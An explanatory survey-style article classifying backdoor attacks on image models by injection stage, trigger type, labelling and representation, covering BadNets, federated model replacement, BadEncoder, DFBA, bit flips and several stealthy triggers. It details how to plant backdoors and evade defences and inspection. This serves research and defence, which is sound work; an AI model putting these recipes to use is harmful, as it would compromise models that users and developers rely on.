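# Classifying backdoor attacks on computer-vision models by injection stage, trigger type, labelling and representation

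## What a backdoor in an image model is and how it is measured

A backdoor attack tampers with a machine-learning model so that it behaves normally on ordinary inputs but gives an output chosen by the attacker whenever the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. In computer vision, the trigger may be a sticker on a road sign or a faint pattern spread across the whole image. The hidden behaviour is called a backdoor or, in some papers, a "trojan".

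The simplest target is an image classifier, a program that takes the pixel values of an image and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as the ten digits or a set of road signs. Its answer is the class with the highest probability. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple arithmetic units, or neurons, whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called parameters. A developer collects a training set of images with known labels and runs an algorithm that adjusts the parameters until the network's answers match the labels as closely as possible. The developer then measures accuracy on labelled images not used in training.

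All this is expensive, so developers often download their images, rent someone else's computers or start from a network that someone else has trained. The survey *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) lists these as the three classic situations in which a backdoor can get into a model.

### BadNets, the base example

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) developed the attack on which most later ones build. The US standards institute NIST (2025) counts it as the first backdoor poisoning attack, where poisoning means tampering with training. In the paper's scenario, a user sends a network design to an outside trainer, who returns the trained parameters. She does not fully trust the trainer, so she tests the network on images she has kept private and rejects it if its accuracy falls below a set level. The trainer therefore has to plant the backdoor without changing the design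 or losing accuracy on clean images.

Their first experiment used MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, on which an honestly trained network reached 99.5% accuracy. The trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner. That corner is dark in every ordinary image, so nothing could set off the backdoor by accident. The attack then ran as follows:

- Pick a random share of the training images and make a copy of each with the corner pixel lit.
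- Give each copy the label the attacker wants, for example "5" for a picture of a 1.
- Add the copies to the training set and train the network on the enlarged set.
- Test the result twice, on clean images and on images with the pixel lit.

Gu and his co-authors did this for all 90 ordered pairs of different digits. The error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. On images with the lit pixel, the network gave the attacker's digit at least 99.91% of the time. A harder version, in which the trigger shifts every digit up by one, worked on more than 99% of the marked images. The attack succeeded even when backdoored images made up only 10% of the training set. Larger shares made the backdoor more reliable but lowered accuracy on clean images somewhat.

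The backdoor works because training rewards whatever predicts the label, and on the poisoned copies the lit pixel predicts it perfectly. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) describe one common view, that the network learns a separate shortcut rule for the trigger, largely unconnected to the features it uses for its main task. The digit networks fit this view, since some of their first-layer filters appeared to respond specifically to the trigger.

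In the second and better-known experiment, the network located and classified US traffic signs in photographs, and the trigger was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note. The poisoned training images were of stop signs with the square added, labelled "speed limit". The backdoored network's average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network without the backdoor, and it classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Pictures of a bomb and a flower also worked as triggers, with rates of 94.2% and 93.7%. Gu and colleagues then stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

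The user's acceptance test would not have caught the backdoor, because she tested only clean images, and the model behaves almost normally on those.

### Notation and the two measures

A little notation makes it possible to compare attacks, and most of what follows comes from Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a survey of attacks and defences. Write f for the model, so that f(x) is its answer for image x, and y for the correct label. The trigger operator T(x; τ) takes an image x and returns the same image with the trigger applied. The symbol τ stands for the trigger's settings: for a patch, its content and position; for a pattern mixed into the image, its strength. The target class t is the answer the attacker wants. If the training set has N images and the attacker tampers with M of them, the poisoning rate is

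ρ = M / N.

The two basic measures are probabilities over test images:

- Clean accuracy = Pr[ f(x) = y ], the share of ordinary test images that the model gets right.
- Attack success rate = Pr[ f(T(x; τ)) = t, given that y ≠ t ], the share of triggered test images that receive the attacker's answer, counting only images that do not belong to the target class already.

An attacker needs both accuracy on clean images and attack success rate to be high. A model that labels every image "airplane" has a perfect attack success rate for that target, but the first accuracy check would expose it.

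CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, shows the scale. It has 50,000 training images, so a poisoning rate of 0.3% means 150 images. Suppose the attacker takes 150 pictures of cats, trucks and so on, puts a patch on each and labels them all "airplane". They join 5,000 genuine airplanes, and roughly 3% of the images with that label are now fakes. After training, the tester turns to the 10,000 test images, 1,000 per class. Say the model classifies 9,300 of them correctly when they are clean: clean accuracy is 93%. The tester then puts the patch on the 9,000 images that do not show airplanes, and the model answers "airplane" for 8,550 of them. The attack success rate is 95%. (These test results are invented for the arithmetic.)

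The second count excludes the 1,000 airplanes because a patched airplane classified as "airplane" is not evidence of a backdoor. If they were included, a clean model that ignored the patch would score close to 10%. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) states the exclusion in its formula, and researchers normally follow it, but Abbasi and colleagues give the formula without it. Including the airplanes hardly changes the result for a strong attack (the 95% above would become about 95.5%), but it can make a failed attack look weakly successful.

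Other measurement conventions also vary. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) counts an answer only if the model gives it a probability above 0.85, on the grounds that face-recognition systems often use such a threshold. It also uses a third measure, the success rate with a wrong trigger. An attacker wants this rate to be zero, because a backdoor that any odd-looking image can activate is a poor one.

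*BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences, uses five poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%, or 50 to 5,000 images on CIFAR-10. Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025), in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, cite earlier work in which a rate of 0.1% was enough for a success rate of nearly 98%. Xu and Koffas (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, applied the BadNets recipe at a 5% rate to the small images of CIFAR-10. Using ResNet-18, a common 18-layer network, they measured a clean accuracy of 93.13% and an attack success rate of 100%. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, which has larger and more varied photographs, the corresponding figures were 80.65% and 91.03%.

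That second pair matters because so many published results come from easy datasets. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that over 73% of the defences had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, while only about 20% of the papers used the full ImageNet-1K benchmark.

### Adversarial examples and other kinds of poisoning

Backdoors are easily confused with adversarial examples, which require no change to the model. The attacker instead changes a test image, often too slightly for a person to notice, until the model misclassifies it. NIST classifies this attack as "evasion". Gu and colleagues describe adversarial inputs as bugs in non-malicious models, whereas their own attack introduces a backdoor into the model.

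Researchers have attacked stop-sign recognition with both adversarial examples and backdoors. An adversarial attacker must find a sticker pattern that fools a clean network (one trained without a backdoor), whereas the BadNets attacker can choose any sticker because the network has been trained to react to it. In one version of the BadNets traffic-sign experiment, the trigger was meant to produce any wrong answer. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) calls this an untargeted attack, as opposed to a targeted one, which has a fixed target class. The trigger, a yellow square, lowered a clean network's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%, so it causes some errors even without a backdoor. It lowered the backdoored network's accuracy from 86.4% to 1.3%.

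Li and colleagues also note that adversarial attackers must compute their perturbation by querying the model many times, while backdoor attackers know their trigger in advance. This is true of a Post-it note but not of every backdoor. Grond, an attack that Xu and Koffas propose, computes its trigger with a version of a standard method for making adversarial examples, and then trains the backdoor in. "Universal" adversarial perturbations, which are single patterns that fool a model with no backdoor on most images, also look very much like triggers to someone who sees only the model's inputs and outputs. It is safer to classify a pattern by the model's history and call it a backdoor if someone has interfered with the model or its training to make the pattern work.

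Some poisoning aims only to ruin the model's performance and does not create a backdoor. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) describes small changes to training images that more than halved the CIFAR-10 test accuracy of five common networks, which scored between 92% and 95% after clean training. Attacks like this have no trigger, and they lower clean accuracy, which a backdoor attacker tries to preserve. NIST therefore considers such poisoning usually detectable through ordinary performance monitoring.

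Targeted poisoning, a subtler related attack, also keeps clean accuracy high. It makes the model misclassify a few images chosen in advance, without changing them at test time. It too has no trigger, so the attacker cannot extend the effect to a new image by adding a patch.

### The five axes of Abbasi and colleagues

BadNets combines a visible patch, false labels and tampering through the training data. Later attacks change one or more of these choices, and a classification has to record which ones. The survey by Abbasi and colleagues, published in September 2025, uses five axes, each a property with its own list of possible values.

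| Axis | What it records | Values | BadNets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection stage | Where the attacker intervenes | Dataset poisoning; modification of the model or its parameters; injection at inference, when the model is in use | Dataset poisoning |
| Trigger type | What activates the backdoor | Patch or sticker; blended, invisible or frequency-based pattern; semantic attribute, such as glasses; transformation of the image, such as a slight warp | Patch |
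| Labelling | Whether poisoned images get false labels | Dirty-label; clean-label, including feature collision | Dirty-label |
| Representation | How the model encodes the backdoor | Instance-specific; class-level; hijacked neurons or parameters; distributed over many layers | Class-level |
| Target task | What the model is for | Classification; object detection; segmentation; video; multimodal and other tasks | Classification |

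In a clean-label attack, the poisoned images keep labels that a human would accept as correct. One way to make such an attack work is feature collision, in which the attacker alters an image so that the network's internal activations for it resemble those for a different image. "Class-level" means that the network's internal representations of triggered images of all kinds lie among those of genuine images of the target class.

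In their survey, Abbasi and colleagues aim to use "several independent dimensions rather than a single linear ordering", since attacks can agree in one respect and differ in another. The same work may therefore appear under several headings. They arrange defences along the same axes, hoping to show which defences plausibly counter which attacks and which attacks have no defence. Their preliminary section, however, lists the defender's access to the model and its training data as the fifth axis instead of the target task. The defender's access would not help to tell two attacks apart, so the target task is the more useful axis for classifying attacks.

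The last column of the table gives the usual classification of BadNets, which fits the original paper only loosely. The traffic-sign network in that paper was a detector, which had to find the signs before it could classify them. Later authors generally treat BadNets as an attack by someone who only supplies poisoned data, but in the 2017 paper the attacker was the trainer, who controlled the whole training process and could set parameters by hand.

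In the last experiment by Gu and colleagues, a user takes the backdoored US network and retrains its final layers to recognise Swedish signs. The backdoor partly survived, with accuracy at 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. Gu and colleagues had noticed three groups of neurons in the US network that fired only when the trigger was present, so they multiplied the input weights of those neurons by 20 before handing the network over. Accuracy dropped to 45.1% on triggered signs and 68.3% on clean ones. Multiplying the weights is parameter modification, so the founding example of dataset poisoning has two values on the injection axis.

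## Injection stage: where the attacker intervenes

The injection axis classifies attacks by where the attacker intervenes, which determines what the attacker can change. The BadNets attackers trained the US traffic sign network themselves, so they could multiply weights before handing it over, whereas someone who only uploads photographs to a public collection cannot. The injection stage also determines what defenders can examine afterwards, which may be a folder of training images, a file of parameters, or nothing until the model is running.

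Abbasi and colleagues distinguish three injection stages, of which dataset poisoning is the clearest. Modification of the model or its parameters covers several quite different attacks, and injection at inference may not cover any backdoors.

### Poisoned training data

A data poisoner controls some of the training images, sometimes their labels too, and nothing else. Xu and Koffas write the victim's training as a search for the parameters θ that give the smallest average loss on the poisoned dataset D:

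minimise over θ: average of ℓ( f(x; θ), y ) over all (x, y) in D.

The loss ℓ measures how far the model's answer is from the label. The poisoner can change the dataset D, but the victim chooses the loss, the network design, the length of training and everything else, so the poisoner has to plant images that will work under the victim's choices. Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, consider this a realistic threat because many public datasets rely on volunteers or on images fetched from the internet.

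The evidence stays in the victim's hands, since a defender who has kept the training set can search it for altered images.

Attackers can exploit image resizing to make poisoned data harder to find. Networks usually take images of a fixed size, often 224 by 224 pixels, so software shrinks larger pictures first. Gao and colleagues describe an attack in which a picture shows a sheep at full size but a wolf after shrinking. A person checking the stored files sees a correctly labelled sheep, while the network trains on the wolf. Attackers can hide images that carry a trigger in the same way. A defender therefore has to check the images after resizing.

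### Control of the training procedure

Someone who runs the training can change both D and ℓ. Xu and Koffas describe attacks that add a penalty to the loss so that triggered and clean images produce similar activations inside the network, which defeats defences that look for a difference in activations. A poisoner can pursue the same goal only through the choice of images, for example by adding some triggered images with correct labels. According to Gao and colleagues, an attacker who controls training can always modify the loss to evade known defences. They judge the attack success rate to be highest when the victim has outsourced training.

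The evidence available to the user also differs. In the outsourcing scenario, the user supplies the training data and the trainer privately adds poisoned copies. The user's own copy is clean, so searching it would not reveal the attack, and she can examine only the returned parameters.

An attacker can influence training without ever seeing the data, the network or the result, by tampering with the part of a shared software library that computes the loss. Gao and colleagues call this code poisoning. The victim trains her own network on her own clean images, but the altered code creates triggered images during training and adds a backdoor term to the loss. In one demonstration, the network's main task was to count the faces in a photo, and its hidden task was to recognise particular people. The evidence of the attack is in the source code, although Gao and colleagues note that loss code is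 hard to audit in practice.

The three-value axis has no separate value for any of this, but Xu and Koffas distinguish attackers who control a small part of the data, attackers who also control training, and attackers who edit the weights directly.

WaNet and the Input-Aware attack, both well known, show how easily the first two powers are confused. WaNet uses a slight warp of the image as its trigger, and the Input-Aware attack uses a generator network to make a different trigger for each image. Abbasi and colleagues list both under dataset poisoning. Xu and Koffas cite WaNet among the poisoned-data attacks in their introduction, but they put both attacks under control of training when they set out what each attacker controls. It is safer to assume control of training for both. The Input-Aware attacker also has to train the generator. A data supplier could in principle submit WaNet's warped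 images with false labels, since a warp is only an edit to an image, but results from an attacker who ran the training would not show how well that works.

### Malicious updates in federated learning

In federated learning, many devices train one model together without sharing their data. In each round a server sends the current model G to a few participants. Each of them trains it on private data and returns a changed model L, and the server averages the changes:

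new G = G + (η / n) × sum of (L − G) over the selected participants.

Here n is the total number of participants and η is a learning rate that the server sets. An attacker who takes over one participant, such as a phone infected with malware, controls that phone's data, its training and the numbers it sends back, but not the server or the other participants.

Simply training on poisoned images does not get such an attacker far, because averaging dilutes the contribution of any one phone. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, proposed "model replacement" instead. The attacker trains a backdoored model X and submits

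G + (n / η) × (X − G).

When the server multiplies this change by η / n, the two factors cancel, and the new joint model is close to X. This works only if the honest participants' changes roughly cancel one another, which they tend to do once the model has nearly finished learning.

In the image experiment, 100 participants trained a CIFAR-10 classifier, 10 per round, with η = 1, so the attacker multiplied its change by 100. The backdoor made the model classify certain cars as birds: green cars, cars with racing stripes, or cars in front of a striped wall. One malicious participant in one round raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100%. The rate then declined gradually, and accuracy on the main task did not suffer. Data poisoning failed to introduce the backdoor in a single round. When the attacker could take part repeatedly, controlling 1% of the participants worked as well as poisoning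 the data of 20% of them.

This comparison of the two powers is useful because both attackers have the same position and differ only in whether they may alter the training and the update. The test was narrow, though, because Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured each backdoor's success on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of just three images. They also tried a pixel-pattern trigger like that of BadNets. Model replacement planted this backdoor, while data poisoning's success rate stayed at 10%, the share of test images that really show birds.

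The evidence of a federated attack is the malicious update, and often nobody can look at it. Many systems use secure aggregation, which shows the server only the combined result, so the server cannot tell that one contribution was odd or who sent it. Without secure aggregation, an update multiplied by 100 is conspicuous. The attacker can respond by adding a second term to the training loss:

loss = α × (classification loss) + (1 − α) × (how anomalous the update looks).

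Opinions differ on how practical model replacement is. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes it as potentially very effective but less realistic in practical systems. The paper describes slow poisoning over many rounds as realistic because it needs no privileged access, but notes that a lone attacker's backdoor may fade as training continues.

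In *DBA*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2020) spread the attack over several participants by cutting one trigger into four pieces and having each malicious participant train on its own piece. At test time, the attacker shows the model the whole trigger. On MNIST, 50 rounds after the attack, the distributed version still succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 21% for a single attacker who had used the complete trigger. Xie and colleagues attributed this difference to splitting the trigger, and a lot of later work followed them.

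The comparison was unfair because the four attackers had injected in four separate rounds and the single attacker in one. *SoK: Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of distributed backdoors and found none that compared a split trigger with a complete one used by the same attackers. It then made that comparison in 875 federated training runs. Adding attackers raised the attack success rate by an average of 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points, depending on the configuration. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed the rate by −16.5 to +18.5 points when the split and complete triggers had equal tuning.

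They also repeated the original experiment on CIFAR-10 with slightly different training settings. After 100 further rounds, the split trigger's success rate was 8.5 points higher than that of a single attacker who injected once. But four attackers with the complete trigger were 22.8 points above that single attacker, and one attacker who injected four times came within 6.1 points of those four. So most of the advantage came from injecting four times. Splitting the trigger helped when its pieces sat in the four corners of the image, but not in the original attack's compact layout.

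In the runs by Lian and co-authors, the best single piece typically reached 86% of the full trigger's success rate, compared with 19% in models trained on the complete trigger. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, wrote that the joint model shows no backdoor effect when only one piece is present. Because the split had planted several partly working triggers, a defender who tests a repair only on the full trigger could miss the partial ones.

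Abbasi and colleagues classify both federated attacks as modification of parameters after training, but neither fits that category well because both take place during training. Lian and co-authors classify the distributed attack as poisoning of local data, although its attackers also scaled up their updates in the 50-round comparison.

### Compromised pre-trained encoders

Developers often start from an encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers called a feature vector, and train a small classifier on its output without changing the encoder. *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) showed that a backdoor in the encoder carries over to classifiers that other people build on it.

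The attacker needs a clean encoder, a collection of unlabelled images and at least one picture of the target class, called the reference image. The attacker has no access to the victim's data or training. The attack retrains the encoder with three terms in the loss:

- Images with the trigger should get feature vectors similar to that of the reference image.
- The reference image should keep roughly the feature vector it had in the clean encoder.
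- Ordinary images should keep theirs too.

The victim's classifier learns which region of the feature space belongs to the target class, and the backdoored encoder maps triggered images into that region. With an encoder trained on CIFAR-10 and a victim's classifier for STL10, another set of photographs in ten classes, the attack success rate was 99.73%, compared with 10.38% for the clean encoder. Across six pairings of datasets, the attack success rate ranged from 95.04% to 99.73%, and clean accuracy mostly changed by no more than one percentage point. All three terms were necessary. Without the last one, clean accuracy fell from about 76% to 50% and the attack success rate fell to 9%.

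The attack's weak point is the reference image. Triggered images receive whatever class the victim's classifier gives that image, and the attacker cannot check this in advance. Jia and colleagues tried three pictures of trucks, one at a time, and got success rates of 99.73%, 11.64% and 0.23%. Using all three together gave a rate of 99.24%, so collecting a few more images largely solves the problem.

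The victim here has trained honestly on clean data, so the only evidence of the attack is in the encoder. Jia and colleagues ran two detection methods, Neural Cleanse and MNTD, on the finished classifiers, and neither detected the backdoored ones. The defender can compare the encoder with the original if the attacker republished someone else's, but has no clean copy for comparison if the attacker is the original provider.

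Attackers can also compromise an encoder in ways other than retraining it. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (Kuniyilh and Machacy, 2026) reviews attacks that poisoned less than 0.1% of the pre-training data, and others in which malicious participants backdoored an encoder during federated training. "Compromised encoder" therefore describes how a backdoor reaches its victim. The attacker may have inserted it earlier by poisoning data, controlling the training or submitting malicious updates.

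### Direct edits to the weights

An attacker who obtains a finished model can also change its parameters without retraining it. Earlier attacks of this kind needed some clean images to decide which weights to change. In *A Data-free Backdoor Injection Approach in Neural Networks*, Lv, Yue and colleagues (2023) reported an attack success rate of nearly 100% without the original training data, but their method still collects substitute images and fine-tunes the model on them.

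DFBA, the attack Cao, Jia and colleagues introduced in *Data Free Backdoor Attacks* (2024), needs neither. It selects one neuron in each layer except the last and edits these neurons to form a path through the network. The first neuron responds only when the pixels in a chosen area closely match the trigger. The following neurons amplify its signal, and the last layer's weights use that signal to raise the target class's score and lower all others. The attacker can choose the trigger's position, but the first neuron's weights determine its pattern.

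Cao and colleagues report an attack success rate of 100% on every dataset and model they tried, with a loss of clean accuracy below 3%. The attack got past six defences. Cao and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, several detection and removal methods must fail against it. A buyer who knew the original model's accuracy might notice a loss close to 3%. An attacker with no images could not measure the loss before publishing the model.

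DFBA leaves the defender only the parameter file to examine. It uses no poisoned images, and the records of the original training are genuine and clean. The edits change very few neurons, but comparing the file with an untouched copy of the model would reveal them immediately, so the file's origin is very important.

### Bit flips in memory

A running model keeps each parameter in memory as a string of bits. Some attackers can flip these bits by exploiting a hardware fault, for instance from another program on the same physical machine. This changes a few of the running model's parameters but leaves the file on disk unchanged.

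Gao and colleagues describe an early attack that planted a backdoor in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 by changing 84 of its 88 million weight bits. The attacker had to know the network's design and parameters and needed a small set of test images. The experiment identified which bits would have to change but did not include the hardware step. On the larger ImageNet dataset, both clean accuracy and attack success rate dropped noticeably.

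Later attacks need far fewer flips. Abbasi and colleagues describe a training-assisted attack, introduced by Dong and co-authors in 2023, in which the attacker trains a model to look benign until a single flipped bit activates a backdoor. The attacker intervenes first in training and then in memory, so the backdoor does not work yet when someone inspects the delivered model. OneFlip, published by another group in 2025, also needs only one flipped bit, and it works on full-precision models, whose weights have not been rounded to save memory.

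Checking the training data cannot reveal attacks that change a model's weights after training. Even if the model file matches the original exactly, the weights in memory may have changed since the program loaded them. A defender would have to check the weights while the model is in use, protect the memory, or monitor the model's inputs and outputs.

Gao and colleagues divide attacks into six routes by the attacker's position and list the kinds of inspection that might work for each. The middle column gives the closest match on the three-value axis.

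| Route | Closest value on the three-value axis | What a defender might inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Code poisoning | None | Finished model; model and inputs in use |
| Outsourced training | Dataset poisoning, parameter modification or both | Finished model; model and inputs in use |
| Pre-trained model | Parameter modification | Finished model; model and inputs in use |
| Data collection | Dataset poisoning | Training data; model and inputs in use |
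| Collaborative (federated) learning | Parameter modification | Finished model |
| After deployment (bit flips and similar) | Parameter modification | Model and inputs in use |

Some entries are debatable. For example, a defender could also inspect a model trained on poisoned data, since it is a file like any other. But the four routes closest to "parameter modification" leave the defender in quite different positions, and only data collection leaves poisoned images in a dataset the defender holds.

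### Injection at inference

Abbasi and colleagues place three attacks under their third value: Input-Aware, AdvTrojan and AnyDoor.

The Input-Aware attacker computes the trigger at inference, from the image to be attacked. But the trigger works only because training has taught the classifier to respond to the generator's patterns, and Abbasi and colleagues list the attack under dataset poisoning as well. Most triggers arrive at inference, including the Post-it on the stop sign. Input-Aware differs because the attacker does not fix the pattern beforehand, which is a property of the trigger rather than the injection stage. AdvTrojan also requires the attacker to tamper with the model before anyone uses it, since it needs both a poisoned model and a specially computed perturbation of the test image.

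AnyDoor, by contrast, requires no access to training. It applies one universal perturbation to the images given to a multimodal model, which accepts both images and text. It is therefore an adversarial attack if attacks are classified by whether the attacker interfered with training.

Gao and colleagues nevertheless say that a universal pattern may be viewed as a "ghost" backdoor, present even in a clean model, though they add that real backdoors usually succeed more often. Bagdasaryan and colleagues distinguish adversarial examples, which exploit the boundaries between classes, from backdoor attacks, which deliberately move those boundaries.

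For a defender, the most important difference is probably the remedy. A backdoored model can in principle be replaced with a clean copy, but this would not help against AnyDoor, which attacks the clean model itself. Lian and co-authors make the same distinction and exclude attacks that only perturb inputs at test time from their review of distributed backdoors.

Bit flips are therefore the only kind of backdoor that an attacker actually injects while the model is in use, yet Abbasi and colleagues classify them as parameter modification. This problem arises because the axis combines what the attacker changes with when they change it. It would be clearer to record the two separately, and to classify what the attacker changes as data, training procedure or parameters. Input-Aware would then be an attack through the training procedure, OneFlip would be an attack on parameters during use, and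 AnyDoor would no longer be included.

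## Trigger type: what activates the backdoor

A trigger in the input activates the backdoor, however the backdoor was injected. Abbasi and colleagues sort triggers into four types: patches, blended or invisible patterns, semantic attributes, and transformations of the image. For most triggers, the operator T(x; τ) has a formula. The examples below show how these formulas differ by applying them to a single pixel of brightness 120, on the usual scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white).

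### Patches and blends

A patch replaces pixels. The attacker chooses a pattern p and a mask m, which is 1 where the patch goes and 0 everywhere else. Then, pixel by pixel,

T(x) = (1 − m) × x + m × p.

Under a white patch, 120 becomes 255. Outside it, the pixel stays at 120. The yellow square in BadNets works this way.

A blend is a weighted average of the whole image and a second image b:

T(x) = (1 − α) × x + α × b.

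If the second image, b, is white at our pixel, a blend ratio α of 0.2 raises the pixel's value from 120 to 147, and a ratio of 0.02 raises it to 123. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* proposed this trigger and tested it on a face-recognition network trained on about 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people. The second image was either a Hello Kitty cartoon or random noise.

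The ratio can differ between training and use. With 115 poisoned images carrying the cartoon at a ratio of 0.02, the attack succeeded 37% of the time when the test images carried it at 0.1, and 83% of the time at 0.2. An attacker can therefore keep the trigger faint in the training set, where somebody may look for it, and strengthen it later. The noise pattern was harder to see than the cartoon at the same ratio, but the attack needed a higher ratio to work. With 115 poisoned images at a ratio of 0.2, it succeeded 97% of the time when the test images carried the pattern at 0.5.

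The same paper combined the two methods by blending only inside a mask:

T(x) = (1 − αm) × x + αm × b.

This is a patch when α = 1 and a blend when m = 1 everywhere, so the first two values on the trigger axis are special cases of the same family.

### Warps, fewer colours and reflections

WaNet adds nothing to the picture and only moves what is already there. Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, draw random shifts for a coarse grid of points (4 × 4 in their experiments), scale them to a small strength, and interpolate smoothly to get a shift for every pixel. The result is a warping field M, and

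T(x) = warp(x, M),

where each pixel takes its new value from the nearby point that M indicates. If that point lies a quarter of the way towards a neighbour of brightness 160, our pixel becomes 0.75 × 120 + 0.25 × 160 = 130. If the neighbour is also 120, nothing changes. One field serves for all images.

Networks trained on warped images tended to learn pixel-level artefacts of the warp instead of the warp itself. Nguyen and Tran therefore added correctly labelled training images with slightly different warps, so that only the intended warp would activate the backdoor. They also asked 40 people, who had learned how each attack worked, to judge whether traffic signs were clean or triggered, using 25 of each per method. The participants were wrong 28% of the time for WaNet, Nguyen and Tran's attack, and at most 7.7% of the time for four earlier triggers, compared with the 50% expected from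 guessing.

BppAttack, which Wang, Zhai and Ma (2022), in *BppAttack*, designed around the limits of human vision, reduces the number of colours. Each colour channel normally has 256 levels, which take eight bits to store. With five bits there are only 32:

T(x) = round( x / 255 × 31 ) / 31 × 255.

Our pixel comes to 14.6 on the shorter scale, rounds to 15 and returns as 123. Rounding alone never moves a value by more than about 4. A second step, dithering, spreads each rounding error over neighbouring pixels so that smooth areas do not break into bands. In a repeat of the WaNet viewing test, people were wrong 49.4% of the time for BppAttack, which is close to guessing, and 30.9% of the time for WaNet. But such small changes are hard for a network to learn. BppAttack needs control of training, and it uses adversarial examples as counterexamples to make the network respond to the colour reduction.

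Reflections take the opposite approach. They are often visible, but people expect them in photographs taken through glass. In Refool, the attack that Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Reflection Backdoor*, proposed,

T(x) = x + r ∗ h,

where r is the reflected picture and ∗ h stands for filtering it to imitate glass. The filter dims the reflection if it is in focus, blurs it if it is out of focus, or doubles it to imitate a thick pane. In the simplest case h is just a number. With h = 0.2 and a reflected pixel of 200, our 120 becomes 160.

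Refool uses reflections as triggers, and they vary from image to image. Liu and colleagues ran trial attacks to pick the 200 most effective reflections from a public photo collection, then added one at random to each poisoned image. The attack success rate was at least 75.16% on five datasets, with less than 3.27% of the training images poisoned. This success rate is lower than most figures for patches, but the poisoned images kept their correct labels, which usually makes an attack harder.

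### Changes to an image's frequencies

The discrete cosine transform, or DCT, rewrites an image as a sum of waves. Low frequencies describe slow changes across the picture, and high frequencies describe fine alternation between neighbouring pixels. A frequency trigger changes the strength of selected waves by an amount δ and converts the result back into pixels:

T(x) = DCT⁻¹( DCT(x) + δ ).

A row of four pixels can be represented as a sum of four waves. If all four pixels are at 120, adding 8 to the strength of one of these waves gives 124, 116, 116, 124, so one change in the frequencies becomes a small change in every pixel. FTrojan, from *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain* (2021), makes its trigger this way in an image's colour channels and leaves the brightness channel alone.

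Because the DCT is linear, a fixed δ adds the same wave pattern to every image, which appears in pixels as a faint overlay much like a blend. "Frequency-based" describes how the attacker designed the trigger more than what it looks like.

An early reason for working with frequencies was that they exposed existing attacks. *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (2021) used the DCT to compare natural images with images carrying the triggers known at the time. Natural images have most of their energy in the low frequencies, while many of the triggers left strong traces in the high ones. A patch leaves such traces because its sharp edges cannot be built from low frequencies alone. The paper also introduced a smooth trigger without these traces and recommended that researchers consider such triggers when building defences.

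Later work showed that a trigger hidden in an image's pixels can be obvious in its frequency spectrum, and vice versa. *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (2021) described the smooth triggers as visible in the image itself. Its own attack alters the frequencies to which the model is most sensitive, and its two proposed defences alter the frequencies of incoming images. According to *A Dual Stealthy Backdoor* (2023), FTrojan's trigger is still visible in the frequency spectrum, as is that of FIBA, which mixes the low frequencies of two images.

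*Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm* (2024) describes an attack that tries to hide the trigger in both the pixels and the frequencies. It notes that the distance between a clean image and its poisoned version is the same in both. In the four-pixel example, the squared change is 64 either way (8², or 4 × 4²). A frequency trigger is therefore exposed less by the size of the change than by where in the spectrum it falls. The 2021 finding describes the triggers of its day well, but a defender can no longer rely on high-frequency traces.

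### Triggers computed from the image

With the triggers described so far, a defender who works out the pattern or rule from one image can apply it to others. The Input-Aware Dynamic attack was designed to prevent this. Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, keep the patch formula but have a generator network g compute the trigger from the image. They set two conditions:

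- Diversity: the triggers for two images must differ by more than some fixed multiple of the difference between the images.
- Non-reusability: the trigger made for one image must not work on another, so f(T(x; g(x′))) = y whenever x and x′ are different images.

The attacker trains the classifier and the generator together. About 10% of the time, an image receives its own trigger and the target label. Another 10% of the time, it receives the trigger of a different image and keeps its correct label, which teaches the classifier to ignore borrowed triggers. The remaining images are clean. The loss also contains the term

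‖x − x′‖ / ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖,

which grows when different images get similar triggers. Without it, the generator settles on one pattern for everything.

On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB (a set of German traffic signs), the attack success rate was between 99.3% and 99.8%. When images carried a trigger made for a different image, the model classified 88.16% of them correctly on CIFAR-10 and 96.80% on GTSRB. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94.65%, so these mismatched triggers still cause some errors there, but a trigger mostly works only on the image it was made for.

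This attacker has to control training, but Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, made image-dependent triggers by poisoning data alone. They used steganography, which hides messages inside pictures. An encoder network takes an image and a short string, such as the name of the target class, and returns an image that looks almost the same. A decoder network learns to read the string back. Training the two together forces the encoder to hide the string where a network can find it but a person cannot.

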